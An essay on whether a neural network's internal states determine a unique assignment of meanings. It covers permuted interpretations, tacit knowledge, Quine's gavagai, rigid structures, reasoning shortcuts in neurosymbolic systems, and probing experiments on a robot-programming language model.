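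In *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, Lappin and Zadrozny defend the theorem. They prove that a version of the tables gives the same meaning to any two expressions that we can always exchange without changing what a sentence means. Mapping each expression to itself doesn't do this. They also argue that the critics add a requirement when they want a compositional semantics to preserve every case of sameness of meaning in *m*. If two expressions have the same meaning in *m* but affect some larger expression differently, no compositional semantics could give them the same value.

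This last observation is correct, but it explains why compositionality isn't empty. Once we have decided what the expressions of a language mean, that settles whether synonyms are interchangeable, and replacing the meanings with tables would only give the expressions different meanings. This criticism doesn't apply to a permuted assignment, which leaves the grammar unchanged and keeps synonyms synonymous. Anyone who accepts the original assignment as compositional must therefore accept the permuted one as well.

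### From sentences to words

If we already knew what whole sentences meant, compositionality would tell us more about their parts. Westerståhl's *On the Compositional Extension Problem* discusses a result that Hodges proved about this. If a word's meaning is its contribution to the meanings of larger expressions, two words are synonyms exactly when exchanging them never changes what those expressions mean. Suppose also that every word occurs in some expression whose meaning we know, and that exchanging synonyms never makes a meaningful expression meaningless. Then there is exactly one way to extend the semantics to the words, but it is unique only in which words it makes synonyms. We would learn that "Dallas" and "Oakland" make different contributions, but we could still relabel those contributions.

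Philosophers also disagree about whether compositionality limits what a word's meaning could be. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, call it the "sovereign test" for theories of word meaning and think that hardly any current theory passes. They reject the theory that meanings are stereotypes, for example, because knowing that a typical pet is perhaps a dog and a typical fish perhaps a trout doesn't help us work out that a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Paul Horwich replies in *Deflating compositionality* (2001) that compositionality places no constraint on theories of word meaning. For him, to mean what "dogs bark" means is simply to result from combining words with the right meanings in the right way. Pagin and Westerståhl object that this implies expressions with different structures can't be synonyms, which is a substantial claim about language.

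Even if Fodor and Lepore are right, their test excludes only theories that use the wrong kind of meaning. A theory on which "Texas" refers to California uses the same kind of meaning as one on which it refers to Texas, so the test can't distinguish them.

### A language with a hundred sentences

The best argument that structure constrains semantics starts from the speaker. In *Reply*, a response to the philosopher Crispin Wright, Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are a hundred possible sentences. "a" names John and "b" names Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy".

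One theory of this language is simply a list of a hundred axioms, such as:

- "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

Another theory has an axiom for each word and one for combining them:

- "a" refers to John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence is true if and only if the object its name refers to satisfies its predicate.

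This second theory needs only 21 axioms, and it gives every sentence the same truth conditions as the list. If a semantic theory only had to give each sentence the right truth conditions, convenience would be our only reason to choose one theory over the other.

Evans thought that facts about how speakers learn and forget could show whether they have a separate ability for each word or have memorised each sentence. Suppose someone understands "Fa", "Fb" and "Ga". If they have a separate ability for each word, they should understand "Gb" without further teaching. If they memorised the sentences one by one, they would have to learn it separately. Similarly, if a speaker with separate abilities forgets "a", they stop understanding every sentence that contains it, whereas a speaker who memorised the sentences could forget "Fa" and still understand "Ga".

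On this account, speakers needn't believe the axioms. Evans defined tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition with a single underlying cause. To know tacitly that "a" refers to John is to have this disposition: when you hear "a" combined with a predicate, and you tacitly know that the predicate is true of exactly the things with some property, you judge that the sentence is true if and only if John has that property. Evans distinguished this from ordinary belief, which can serve many purposes. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it or put it in an enemy's soup, but tacit knowledge of an axiom helps only with understanding sentences.

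Wright (1986) describes this as the view that the axioms correspond to dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and criticises it. Alexander Miller's survey *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) covers three of Wright's criticisms and argues that Wright's alternative presupposes the account it was supposed to replace.

Martin Davies developed the account in *Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory* (1987). He required the structure of a semantic theory to mirror the causal structure of a speaker's ability. If the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of ten sentences, one state in the speaker should help explain why they understand all ten. He also considered a theory that builds the rule for combining words into each predicate's axiom instead of stating it separately, which leaves only 20 axioms.

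Learning and loss don't easily distinguish this theory from the one with 21, but the way speakers revise their understanding might. Suppose a speaker discovers that "Fa" means that John *was* bald. If the speaker has a single state for combining names with predicates and revises it, all hundred sentences will shift to the past tense. Without such a state, the speaker can revise only "F", and "Ga" will still mean that John is happy.

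### Removing John from a network

Evans and Davies had to imagine how speakers might lose or revise an ability, but with a neural network we can remove a state and see what happens. If we trained a network on Evans's language, we could look for a feature that is active whenever a sentence contains "a", and remove it.

| How the network stores the language | Separate states | Sentences affected by removing one state |
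|---|---|---|
| As a list of sentences | 100 | 1 |
| As words and a rule for combining them | 21 | 10 for a word, 100 for the rule |
| As words, with the rule built into each predicate | 20 | 10 |

Replacing a feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Haiku's "Texas" features, is more like Davies's test.

The results will rarely be as neat as in the table. Removing a feature can disturb other parts of the network, in which case losing ten sentences might not mean that one state served all ten. Geiger and colleagues therefore require interventions to be modular, meaning that changing one variable doesn't alter the effect of changing another. For example, if we change two variables, it shouldn't matter which we change first. When this condition holds, a network provides better evidence than Evans could have collected from people.

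Now suppose that we exchange John and Harry. Call them each other's counterparts, and let everyone else be their own counterpart. The new theory has these axioms:

- "a" refers to Harry, and "b" refers to John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if its counterpart is bald.

The other names keep their axioms, the other predicates change in the same way as "F", and the rule for combining words stays the same. "Fa" is then true if and only if Harry satisfies "F", which he does if and only if his counterpart, John, is bald. So the sentence has the same truth conditions as before, and the theory still has 21 axioms. Removing the state for "a" still affects the same ten sentences, and a revision spreads in the same way.

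Both theories give the same answer about which states help explain the understanding of which sentences, and that is what Davies's requirement is about. This holds even if a speaker whose mind mirrored the theory with counterparts would need an extra step to look them up. We may well prefer the axioms without counterparts because they are simpler, but nothing we observed by removing states supports that preference. Evans's definition of a disposition doesn't help either, because it includes a judgement about John and so assumes that the speaker can already think about him. Nobody has established anything comparable for a hidden state in a network.

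### White rabbits

Evans had used compound expressions against Quine several years earlier, in *Identity and Predication* (1975). Quine had imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit. Quine claimed that no evidence could show that "gavagai" wasn't true of those parts instead.

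Evans replied that we should look at how the word combines with others. Suppose the speakers also have a word for "white", and they use "white gavagai" only when the whole rabbit is white. If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts, they should also use the phrase when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, because the foot is a white undetached rabbit part.

Christopher Hookway defended Quine in *Quine* (1988) by suggesting that we reinterpret "white" as well. If "white" is true of any part of a white animal, the white foot of a brown rabbit no longer counts as "white". This solves the original problem, but speakers may also want to say that a brown rabbit has a white foot. "White" would then need one meaning next to words for animals and another next to words for their parts. Evidence of the kind in Evans's later paper could count against this. If speakers who learn "white"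 from rabbits can immediately apply it to feet, they probably have a single state for the word.

A more general reinterpretation would make every word true of the parts of the things it was originally true of. Let *W* be the set of white things, *R* the set of rabbits, and *P*(*W*) and *P*(*R*) the sets of their undetached parts. A toe on the white foot of a brown rabbit belongs to both *P*(*W*) and *P*(*R*), although no white rabbit is present. So

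*P*(*W*) ∩ *P*(*R*) ≠ *P*(*W* ∩ *R*)

where ∩ picks out what two sets have in common. Compositionality alone doesn't exclude even this interpretation. It allows us to choose a new operation for combining words, under which "white gavagai" is true only of the parts of white rabbits. Evans's argument therefore also needs the premise that a compound like "white rabbit" is true of whatever is both white and a rabbit. This is the natural view, though Quine could ask what evidence favours it.

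If we accept the premise, the argument is a good one against undetached parts. It has no force against a full permutation by a proxy function π. Anything in both π(*W*) and π(*R*) is the proxy of a white thing and also the proxy of a rabbit. Since no two objects share a proxy, the white thing is the rabbit. Therefore

π(*W*) ∩ π(*R*) = π(*W* ∩ *R*)

and "white rabbit" is true of the proxies of exactly the white rabbits. A brown rabbit with a white foot has one proxy and its foot has another, so they can't be confused in the way that a rabbit's parts can.

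### Fodor's argument from conjunction

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor tried to establish the missing premise by looking at the inferences people make. Undetached rabbit parts are a special difficulty for his causal theory of content, because they are present whenever a rabbit is.

The first step is to identify a word for "and" from how a speaker reasons. If they infer "*a* is F and G" from "*a* is F" and "*a* is G", and also infer each of these from the compound, we can reasonably interpret the connecting word as conjunction. We can then use it to test interpretations of other words. Suppose the speaker says that a rabbit is white-footed, that it is brown-eared, and therefore that it is white-footed and brown-eared. If the first predicate were true only of white feet and the second only of brown ears, the conclusion could never be true, because nothing is both a foot and an ear.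 The predicates must be true of something that can satisfy both, and the whole rabbit is the obvious candidate.

Greg Ray argued in *Fodor and the Inscrutability Problem* (1997) that Fodor's solution doesn't work. One difficulty is that Hookway's method can be used here too. If "white-footed" is true of every part of a white-footed animal, and "brown-eared" of every part of a brown-eared one, a single whisker can satisfy both. The speaker's inferences are then valid, and "and" has its usual meaning. To exclude this interpretation we need more evidence, such as how the speaker counts. "There is exactly one rabbit here" is false if "rabbit" is true of each ear and foot. Quine would reinterpret "the same rabbit" as "part of the same rabbit", so the critic also has to argue that words for identity should keep their ordinary meaning.

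A full permutation passes all of these tests without any change to "and" or "is identical to". An object's proxy satisfies the new versions of "F" and "G" exactly when the object satisfies the old ones, so every valid inference stays valid. Each rabbit has its own proxy, so counting also gives the same result.

For a neural network, evidence about learning, removal, revision and inference could therefore establish how to divide a theory of its states into axioms. We might find that one state helps with all ten sentences about John, or that "white" makes the same contribution to "white rabbit" as to "white foot". With assumptions about conjunction and identity, we could also reject interpretations that replace one object with many. But for any theory that passes these tests, exchanging objects one to one gives another theory with the same number of axioms, each used for the same sentences.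 We can therefore learn from the evidence that there is an axiom for "a", but not whether it should mention John or Harry.

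## When do fixed relations leave only one assignment?

Exchanging John and Harry worked only because the predicates changed too, so that "is bald" came to mean "has a bald counterpart". We might not allow such changes. If we already know that one step in a network is addition, or that another takes a city to its state, a rival assignment must keep those relations fixed. This rules out many permuted assignments, and in some structures all of them.

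### What survives when the relations stay fixed

Suppose a network has one internal state for each object in some collection, and that links hold between some pairs of states. An assignment *A* gives each state a different object and uses every object. It fits a relation *R* if, for all states *s* and *t*,

*s* is linked to *t* exactly when *R*(*A*(*s*), *A*(*t*)) holds

Every rival that uses the same objects comes from *A* by some permutation π, so that *s* stands for π(*A*(*s*)) instead. Because *A* fits and uses every object, the rival also fits exactly when, for all objects *x* and *y*,

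*R*(*x*, *y*) holds exactly when *R*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) holds

A permutation that meets this condition for every relation we have fixed is an automorphism of the structure. The rival assignments that remain are therefore exactly those that come from automorphisms. The identity permutation, which moves nothing, is always an automorphism. If it is the only one, mathematicians call the structure rigid, and the fixed relations leave only one assignment.

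In the small world of two states and four cities, the only automorphism of "located in" and "capital of" that moves anything swaps the two states, along with their capitals and their other cities. Adding the relation "has more people than" rules out that swap too, because Dallas has more people than Oakland.

Adding a relation can therefore make a structure rigid, but adding objects can remove that rigidity. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are rigid under "less than", since 0 is the only number with nothing below it, 1 is the only number with exactly one number below it, and the rest follow in the same way. If we include the negative integers, we can add 1 to every number without changing the order, so the order no longer determines which number is which.

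### Addition modulo 7

To add modulo 7, we add two of the numbers 0 to 6 and subtract 7 if the total is 7 or more, so 6 + 5 = 4. If we multiply every number by 3, again modulo 7, the sum 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct. Every other sum stays correct because 3*a* + 3*b* = 3(*a* + *b*). The same is true if we multiply by any number from 1 to 6.

| Multiply by | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
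|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

There are no other automorphisms, because an automorphism that sends 1 to *k* must send 2, which is 1 + 1, to *k* + *k*, and in general must send *n* to *kn*. Doubling, which kept Egan's adding device working, is one of the six.

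Since 0 never moves, knowing which state stands for 0 doesn't help. But every other column contains each non-zero number exactly once, so knowing what a single non-zero state stands for tells us the right row and rules out the other five assignments. Requiring the assignment to respect a second relation, multiplication, would also rule them out, because 1 × 1 = 1 becomes *k* × *k* = *k*, which is true only when *k* is 1.

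We get six assignments only if a state means the same thing whether it is the first number, the second number or the answer. If each position could have its own assignment, we could also add *c* to every first number, *d* to every second number and *c* + *d* to every answer. That would give 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 assignments, and we would need three labels to choose between them.

Researchers have reverse-engineered small networks trained on modular addition, usually with a larger modulus than 7. These networks typically place the numbers around circles. With modulus 7, the state for *n* would be at the angle

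2π*fn*/7

where the frequency *f* is a whole number that gives how many times the sequence 0 to 6 goes round the circle. Adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for their sum.

If we multiply the meanings by 3, the state for *n* stands for *m* = 3*n*. Since 5 × 3 = 1 modulo 7, *n* = 5*m*, and the state's angle is 2π(5*f*)*m*/7. Under the new assignment, the same network adds by the same method, but with frequency 5*f*. Different training runs produce different frequencies, so we can't use the changed frequency as a reason to reject the new assignment.

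We can reject it by looking at the input symbols, because the engineer who built the network decided that one of them is "2". If we had the weights but not the names of the symbols, we could still find the state for 0, because 0 is the only *x* with *x* + *x* = *x*. We would need the name of one of the other six to identify the rest.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Engineers usually know what a system's answers mean because they supply the correct answers during training. If the answers keep their usual meanings, multiplying by 3 no longer works, since 2 + 4 would give 4 instead of 6. But the states between input and answer may still be assigned the wrong meanings, and there is a developed theory of when this can happen.

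The theory concerns neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with rules written by people. The network, called a concept extractor, turns an input such as a photograph into a list of concepts, and the rules compute the answer from that list. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first in-depth analysis of how the network can learn the wrong concepts. In one example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training photographs are labeled with the correct action but not with the correct concepts. The network could learn to output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian, and the car would still stop every time it should.

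The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule. An autonomous ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency, so with this concept extractor it would drive on while people were in the road. A system has learned a reasoning shortcut when it gets the right answers from the fixed rules even though its concepts stand for the wrong things.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject, define shortcuts using concept remappings. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian, no red light". A remapping α (alpha) takes *g* to the combination that the network reports, and β (beta) takes a combination to the answer that the rules give. The remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

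β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*)

for every combination *g* in the training data. Unlike a permutation, a remapping can merge two combinations, for example by reporting "red light, no pedestrian" both for a red light and for a pedestrian.

They count the shortcuts for XOR, where the concepts are two bits and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A remapping can send each of the four combinations of bits to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. To keep the answers right, a remapping has to send 00 and 11 each to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each to 01 or 10. That leaves 2² × 2² = 16 remappings. One of these changes nothing, and the other 15 are shortcuts. Only four of the 16 are permutations, since the other 12 send different combinations to the same one.

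The count grows quickly. If *M* combinations lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the count by *M* to the power *M*. In a system that adds two handwritten digits, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so this sum alone multiplies the count by ten billion.

### Conditions for a unique assignment

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the concept extractor. For example, a system that learns digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Training on more sums would expose the mistake. For XOR, however, all 15 shortcuts remain even if the training data contain every combination.

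The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues includes a uniqueness theorem that Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025. The theorem assumes that each input has one true combination of concepts and that each combination has one correct answer. It also assumes that a system that divides its belief between two combinations with different answers must be less certain of any answer than it could have been with one of the combinations alone. Under these conditions, if no remapping is a shortcut, every system that predicts the answers as well as possible has the right concepts. The theorem is about ideal training with unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that an actual training run will produce such a system.

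Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, search for every assignment that satisfies the rules. In one example, four network outputs should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. If each output must have a different digit, eight assignments are possible. Fixing the second output as 1 forces the third to be 2 and leaves two assignments, so a second label, on either the first or last output, leaves only one.

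Takemura and colleagues show that exchanging two meanings at a time isn't enough to test whether an assignment is unique. Suppose that three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and that each output must be one more than the previous one, modulo 3. Swapping any two of these values breaks the rule. But 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy it, because adding the same number to every value doesn't change the differences between them. A label for one output again rules out the alternatives.

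They also find the symmetries of each puzzle, the relabellings that turn every solution into a solution. A puzzle can have no symmetry except the trivial one and still have several solutions. For example, if we add a rule to the last example that the first output isn't 2, the remaining solutions are 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0. Adding 1 turns the first solution into the second, but turns the second into 2, 0, 1, which breaks the new rule.

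This is consistent with what we found about rigid structures, where we knew for every pair of states whether the relation held. A puzzle's rules usually give only some of these facts, and here they leave out whether the second or the third output is 2. We can infer that the assignment is unique only if the relation is rigid and the network's behaviour reveals enough of it.

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking for uniqueness is, in general, as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method does that quickly in every case. They tested eight standard tasks with a program that stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. When the program required different outputs to have different meanings, it found no shortcuts in two of the tasks. In a task where even digits appear only with even digits, and odd with odd, the requirement reduced the number of shortcuts from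 35 to one. Without the requirement, one or two labels were enough to remove every shortcut from each of the four tasks with handwritten digits. A driving task with 21 concepts needed 21 labels, one for every concept. However, they used only a few artificial examples to represent that task, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this definition of symmetry is a poor fit for tasks with several kinds of concept, because it relabels a single set of values. One of the eight tasks has separate values for colour, shape, material and size, and its rule is that two objects must match in colour, shape and material. If we put all the values in one numbered list, symmetry fails to account for 90.91% of the pairs of solutions, and which shapes count as interchangeable depends on the order in which a file lists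 them. If each concept of each object can have its own relabelling, symmetry accounts for every pair. For example, swapping red and blue for both objects doesn't affect whether the rule is satisfied, because the objects match in colour under the new names exactly when they matched under the old ones.

All of these results assume that people wrote the rules. In a language model, training produces both the features and the later layers that use them, so we first have to establish that a particular step means "capital of". Otherwise the relations can change along with the values, and the permuted assignments we ruled out become possible again.

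### Which shortcuts does training select?

A count of possible shortcuts doesn't predict which of them a network will learn. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on parity (three-bit XOR) and on the sum of two handwritten digits. The training data contained every combination of concepts. They trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind for each task. All the parity models learned shortcuts, and so did 83% to 100% of the models that added digits. When they made the systems recognise each concept separately, none of the models learned a shortcut.

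The parity result makes sense if one network reads every bit. The only swap it can make is to exchange 0 and 1 everywhere, and flipping three bits changes whether their sum is odd. With two bits, the same restriction would leave one shortcut, because flipping both adds 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2 to their sum and leaves the XOR unchanged.

Xu examined individual mistakes in networks that read two handwritten digits separately. Ten models learned to add the digits and ten to multiply them, with only the sums or products as training answers. Xu then gave each model 2,000 new pairs. The models that added never misread a pair in a way that kept the sum right. The models that multiplied misread 94 pairs without changing the product, which was 0 in every case.

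This is what we should expect from the arithmetic. If the system recognises one digit as 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is. Let *p*₁(0) and *p*₂(0) be the probabilities that the system gives to 0 for the two digits. The probability that it gives to a product of 0 is

1 − (1 − *p*₁(0))(1 − *p*₂(0))

When *p*₁(0) is close to 1, this is close to 1 for any *p*₂(0), so training does little to correct a mistake about the second digit. Xu tested this explanation by redefining multiplication so that 7 took over the role of 0. After that change, all 33 mistakes that left the answer correct occurred where the answer was 7.

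The models didn't make every mistake the rules allow. For instance, none confused 1 + 1 with 0 + 2 in 600 tests on pairs that add up to 2, though the sum would have been the same. Xu also calculated that if each model misread the two digits independently at its usual rate, it would make an average of 6.2 mistakes that preserve the product. The models averaged 9.4. So the rules explain where the mistakes occur, but independent misreadings don't fully explain how often.

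The models in this experiment read about 97% of the pairs correctly, so these errors were occasional, not a permanent exchange of meanings. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about permuted assignments. For ordinary addition, a permanent exchange is impossible if the training data contain every pair and the same network reads both digits. If the network reads *a* as π(*a*), the pair (*a*, *a*) gives π(*a*) + π(*a*) = *a* + *a*, so π(*a*) = *a*.

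### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for shortcuts either excludes some remappings or makes the system admit that it can't choose between them.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Label some concepts | The network reports the labelled concepts correctly | Outside information |
| Add tasks | The answers to every task stay right | More relations, with outside information about the new answers |
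| Restrict the architecture | The network translates each concept separately | Structure |
| Reconstruct the input | The network never merges two combinations | Structure |
| Express uncertainty | The system spreads its belief over the rivals | Neither |

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If the labels cover every concept in every possible combination, only the correct remapping is left. But labels are expensive, and partial labels may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues measured performance on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both false reports and omissions. One system scored 71.4 for its driving decisions but 39.4 for its concepts. With concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5, while its decision score fell to 68.2.

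In a small arithmetic experiment, training on a second task greatly improved concept scores. The three systems saw only three pairs of digits. Their scores were about 0 when they learned only to add and between 38 and 78 when they learned only to multiply. When they learned both, all three scored above 98. Adding multiplication to addition modulo 7 has the same effect, because few remappings preserve both relations. But people also had to supply the correct products, so the improvement didn't come from structure alone.

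Restricting the architecture requires no extra labels, but the designer must know that the concepts are separate and, if one network processes them all, that they are of the same kind. The restriction worked when the training data included every combination, but it failed on the task that keeps even and odd digits apart. In that task, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and swapping the meanings of the even and odd digits could leave every sum correct. One system scored 99.3 for its sums and 0.2 for its concepts, even though it processed each digit separately.

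Reconstruction requires the system to rebuild the input from its concepts, along with some information about style, such as handwriting. A network that assigns the same concept to a 2 and a 3 can't do this well. The requirement therefore excludes merging, but it doesn't exclude any permutation, because the system can rebuild a 2 from any concept reserved for 2s, whatever its name. Reconstruction would reduce the 16 remappings for XOR to four. On the task with even and odd digits, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at about 0, and concept labels alone raised them to 21.5 at best. Marconato and colleagues also combined labels with a penalty that pushes the network toward using all the digits equally often. One system then reached 98.6, but another reached only 41.5.

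If no further information is available, a system can at least express its uncertainty. A confusion set is a set of concepts that can replace one another without changing any answer. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, show that we can find these sets from the symmetries of the rules. Let *G* be the group of permutations that leave every answer unchanged, and let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the network gives to concept *c* for input *x*. They replace this with an average over all the permutations in *G*:

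*p̄*(*c* | *x*) = (1/|*G*|) × the sum of *p*(*g*⁻¹(*c*) | *x*) over every *g* in *G*

Here |*G*| is the number of permutations and *g*⁻¹ reverses *g*. They tried this on handwritten digits from 0 to 5, with a rule that gives 1 and 2 the same answer and 3, 4 and 5 the same answer. If the original network assigns a probability near 1 to a picture showing a 3, the average assigns about one third each to 3, 4 and 5. The probability of each answer stays the same, because the permutations only move probability between concepts that share an answer.

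The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits from 1 to 5 fell from 0.588 to 0.013, while the accuracy of the answers stayed at 0.996. An ensemble of five networks, trained to disagree where the answers allowed it, had a gap of 0.102. But Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave their method the correct group, which they derived from the rule. For a network whose rules we don't know, we would have to discover the symmetries first, and even with the correct average we couldn't tell which of the three digits is in the picture.

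## Can an experiment tell true meanings from reassigned ones?

In a small artificial world, researchers decide what every symbol means, so they can exchange some of the meanings and check whether a network's internal states fit the new ones equally well. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) reports this test on a language model that writes programs for a robot. The true meanings fitted better than either of two alternatives. The result is real, but it depends on which meanings the researchers exchanged and which they kept.

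### A robot on a grid

The robot comes from Karel, a programming language developed at Stanford in the 1970s for teaching beginners. It moves around an eight-by-eight grid that contains obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard used five operations: move forward one square unless an obstacle is in the way, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Their programs are lists of these operations, without loops or conditions.

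The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text consists of the five starting grids and the five final grids, printed row by row, followed by the program. The texts never show the grid partway through a program. The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next symbol in these texts, then gave it 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids. It wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them.

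To see whether the model kept track of the robot, they recorded its internal activity as it wrote each operation and averaged this across the layers. They then trained probes to predict three things from the resulting vector of 1,024 numbers: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

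The scores rose as the model got better at writing programs, but what Jin and Rinard call the "syntactic record" hypothesis could also explain this. The vector may contain only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far. Because the probe is trained on the correct answers, it could learn to work out the robot's position from that list, in which case the probe, rather than the model, would be interpreting the program.

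### Two other meanings for the same programs

To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the five operations new meanings in two ways.

| Operation | Original meaning | "Flip" | "Adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | Pick up a marker | Pick up a marker | Turn right |
| putMarker | Put down a marker | Put down a marker | Turn left |
| turnRight | Turn right | Turn left | Move |
| turnLeft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
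| move | Move | Move | Turn left |

They left the model and its vectors unchanged but ran the same programs on the same starting grids under the new meanings. The robot followed different paths, and they trained new probes to predict these paths from the old vectors. If the vectors contain only a record of the program, the new probes should predict the new paths about as well as the original probes predicted the original ones.

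The table gives the scores for the current state, which is the robot's situation after the operation that the model is about to write.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings have the highest score in every row, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. They also checked whether the gap widened as the model got better at writing programs. With linear probes, it widened for both alternatives. With probes that had two hidden layers, the trend was statistically significant for the flip but not for the adversarial meanings.

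### Why a stronger probe can narrow the gap

The flip gap falls from 5.9 points with linear probes to 1.7 with two hidden layers. The robot's direction helps to explain why. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. Suppose the robot starts in direction *s* and the original program leaves it facing *d*. Under the flip, each right turn becomes a left turn and vice versa, so the robot ends up facing

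*d*′ = 2*s* − *d* (modulo 4)

If the robot started facing north or south, 2*s* is 0, and we get the flipped direction by exchanging east and west. If it started facing east or west, 2*s* is 2, and we exchange north and south instead. To read the flipped direction, a probe that can read *d* from the vector also needs to find the starting direction and use it to choose between these two exchanges. A probe with a hidden layer can do this, but a linear probe can't easily do it because it can only add up separate contributions.

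Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) set out a more general reason in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that the internal states of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does, as long as different sentences always produce different states. If different texts also always produce different states in the robot model, its states determine the text, and the text determines where the robot would go under any set of rules. A perfect probe would then score equally well on all three sets of meanings. The gap therefore measures how easily a limited probe can extract the robot's situation, rather than how much information about it the states contain.

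The gap doesn't always shrink, though. For the adversarial meanings, it grows from 10.1 points to 12.4 with one hidden layer, then falls to 6.2 with two. Perhaps the first hidden layer helps the probe read the original state more than it helps with the translation. The gap also depends on which state the probe has to predict. With two hidden layers, it is only 2.3 points for the state two operations earlier but 11.6 for the state two operations later. Apparently, a strong probe can do most of the interpreting itself when the operations are already in the text.

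### Removing the final grids

In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard point out two problems with their first experiment. First, the prompts included the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Second, the adversarial meanings changed the two marker operations, which originally had no effect on the robot's position or direction, into turns. The probe then has more to keep track of, which alone might lower its score.

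The new experiment used random programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting grid. It kept the meanings of the marker operations and exchanged those of the other three, so that "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move", and "move" meant "turn right". A language with these meanings is the original language with three words exchanged, so it is no harder to learn.

The original meanings still scored higher. For states after six to ten operations, which the model had seen as final grids during training, the difference was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For shorter and longer programs it was about 4 and 7. This is better evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis than the first experiment, and here the stronger probe had the larger gap.

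However, when Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was close to zero. In the first paper, when they replaced the final grids with blank ones, probes with two hidden layers had already scored about the same on the original meanings (63.8) and the flip (63.7), but 51.3 on the adversarial meanings. Much of the flip gap in the main experiment may therefore come from the final grids in the prompt.

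Jin and Rinard attribute the null result to the similarity between the two sets of paths, since the flipped robot usually follows a reflection of the original path. They add that one failed comparison isn't evidence against their hypothesis, because a single successful one is enough to support it. This is reasonable if we want to know whether the model tracks the robot at all, but the failed comparison matters most for determining whether one of the model's states means "left" or "right".

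### The mirrored world

These experiments all change what the operations mean but not what the states mean. "East" still means east, the third symbol in a row still stands for the third column, and the obstacles stay where they were. The flip therefore makes the robot turn the wrong way in an unchanged world. A permuted assignment can change the world as well.

Suppose we reflect the whole grid left to right. The symbol that meant "turn right" now means "turn left", and vice versa. "East" means west and "west" means east, while "north" and "south" keep their meanings. Everything we used to place in column *c*, including obstacles and markers, is now in column 9 − *c*. To see how this differs from the flip, consider a robot that starts in column 3, facing north, with an obstacle two squares to its right. The program is turnRight, move, move.

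| Stage | Original | Flip | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Column 3, facing north | Column 3, facing north | Column 6, facing north |
| Position of the obstacle | Column 5 | Column 5 | Column 4 |
| After turnRight | Facing east | Facing west | Facing west |
| After the first move | Column 4 | Column 2 | Column 5 |
| After the second move | Column 4 (blocked) | Column 1 | Column 5 (blocked) |

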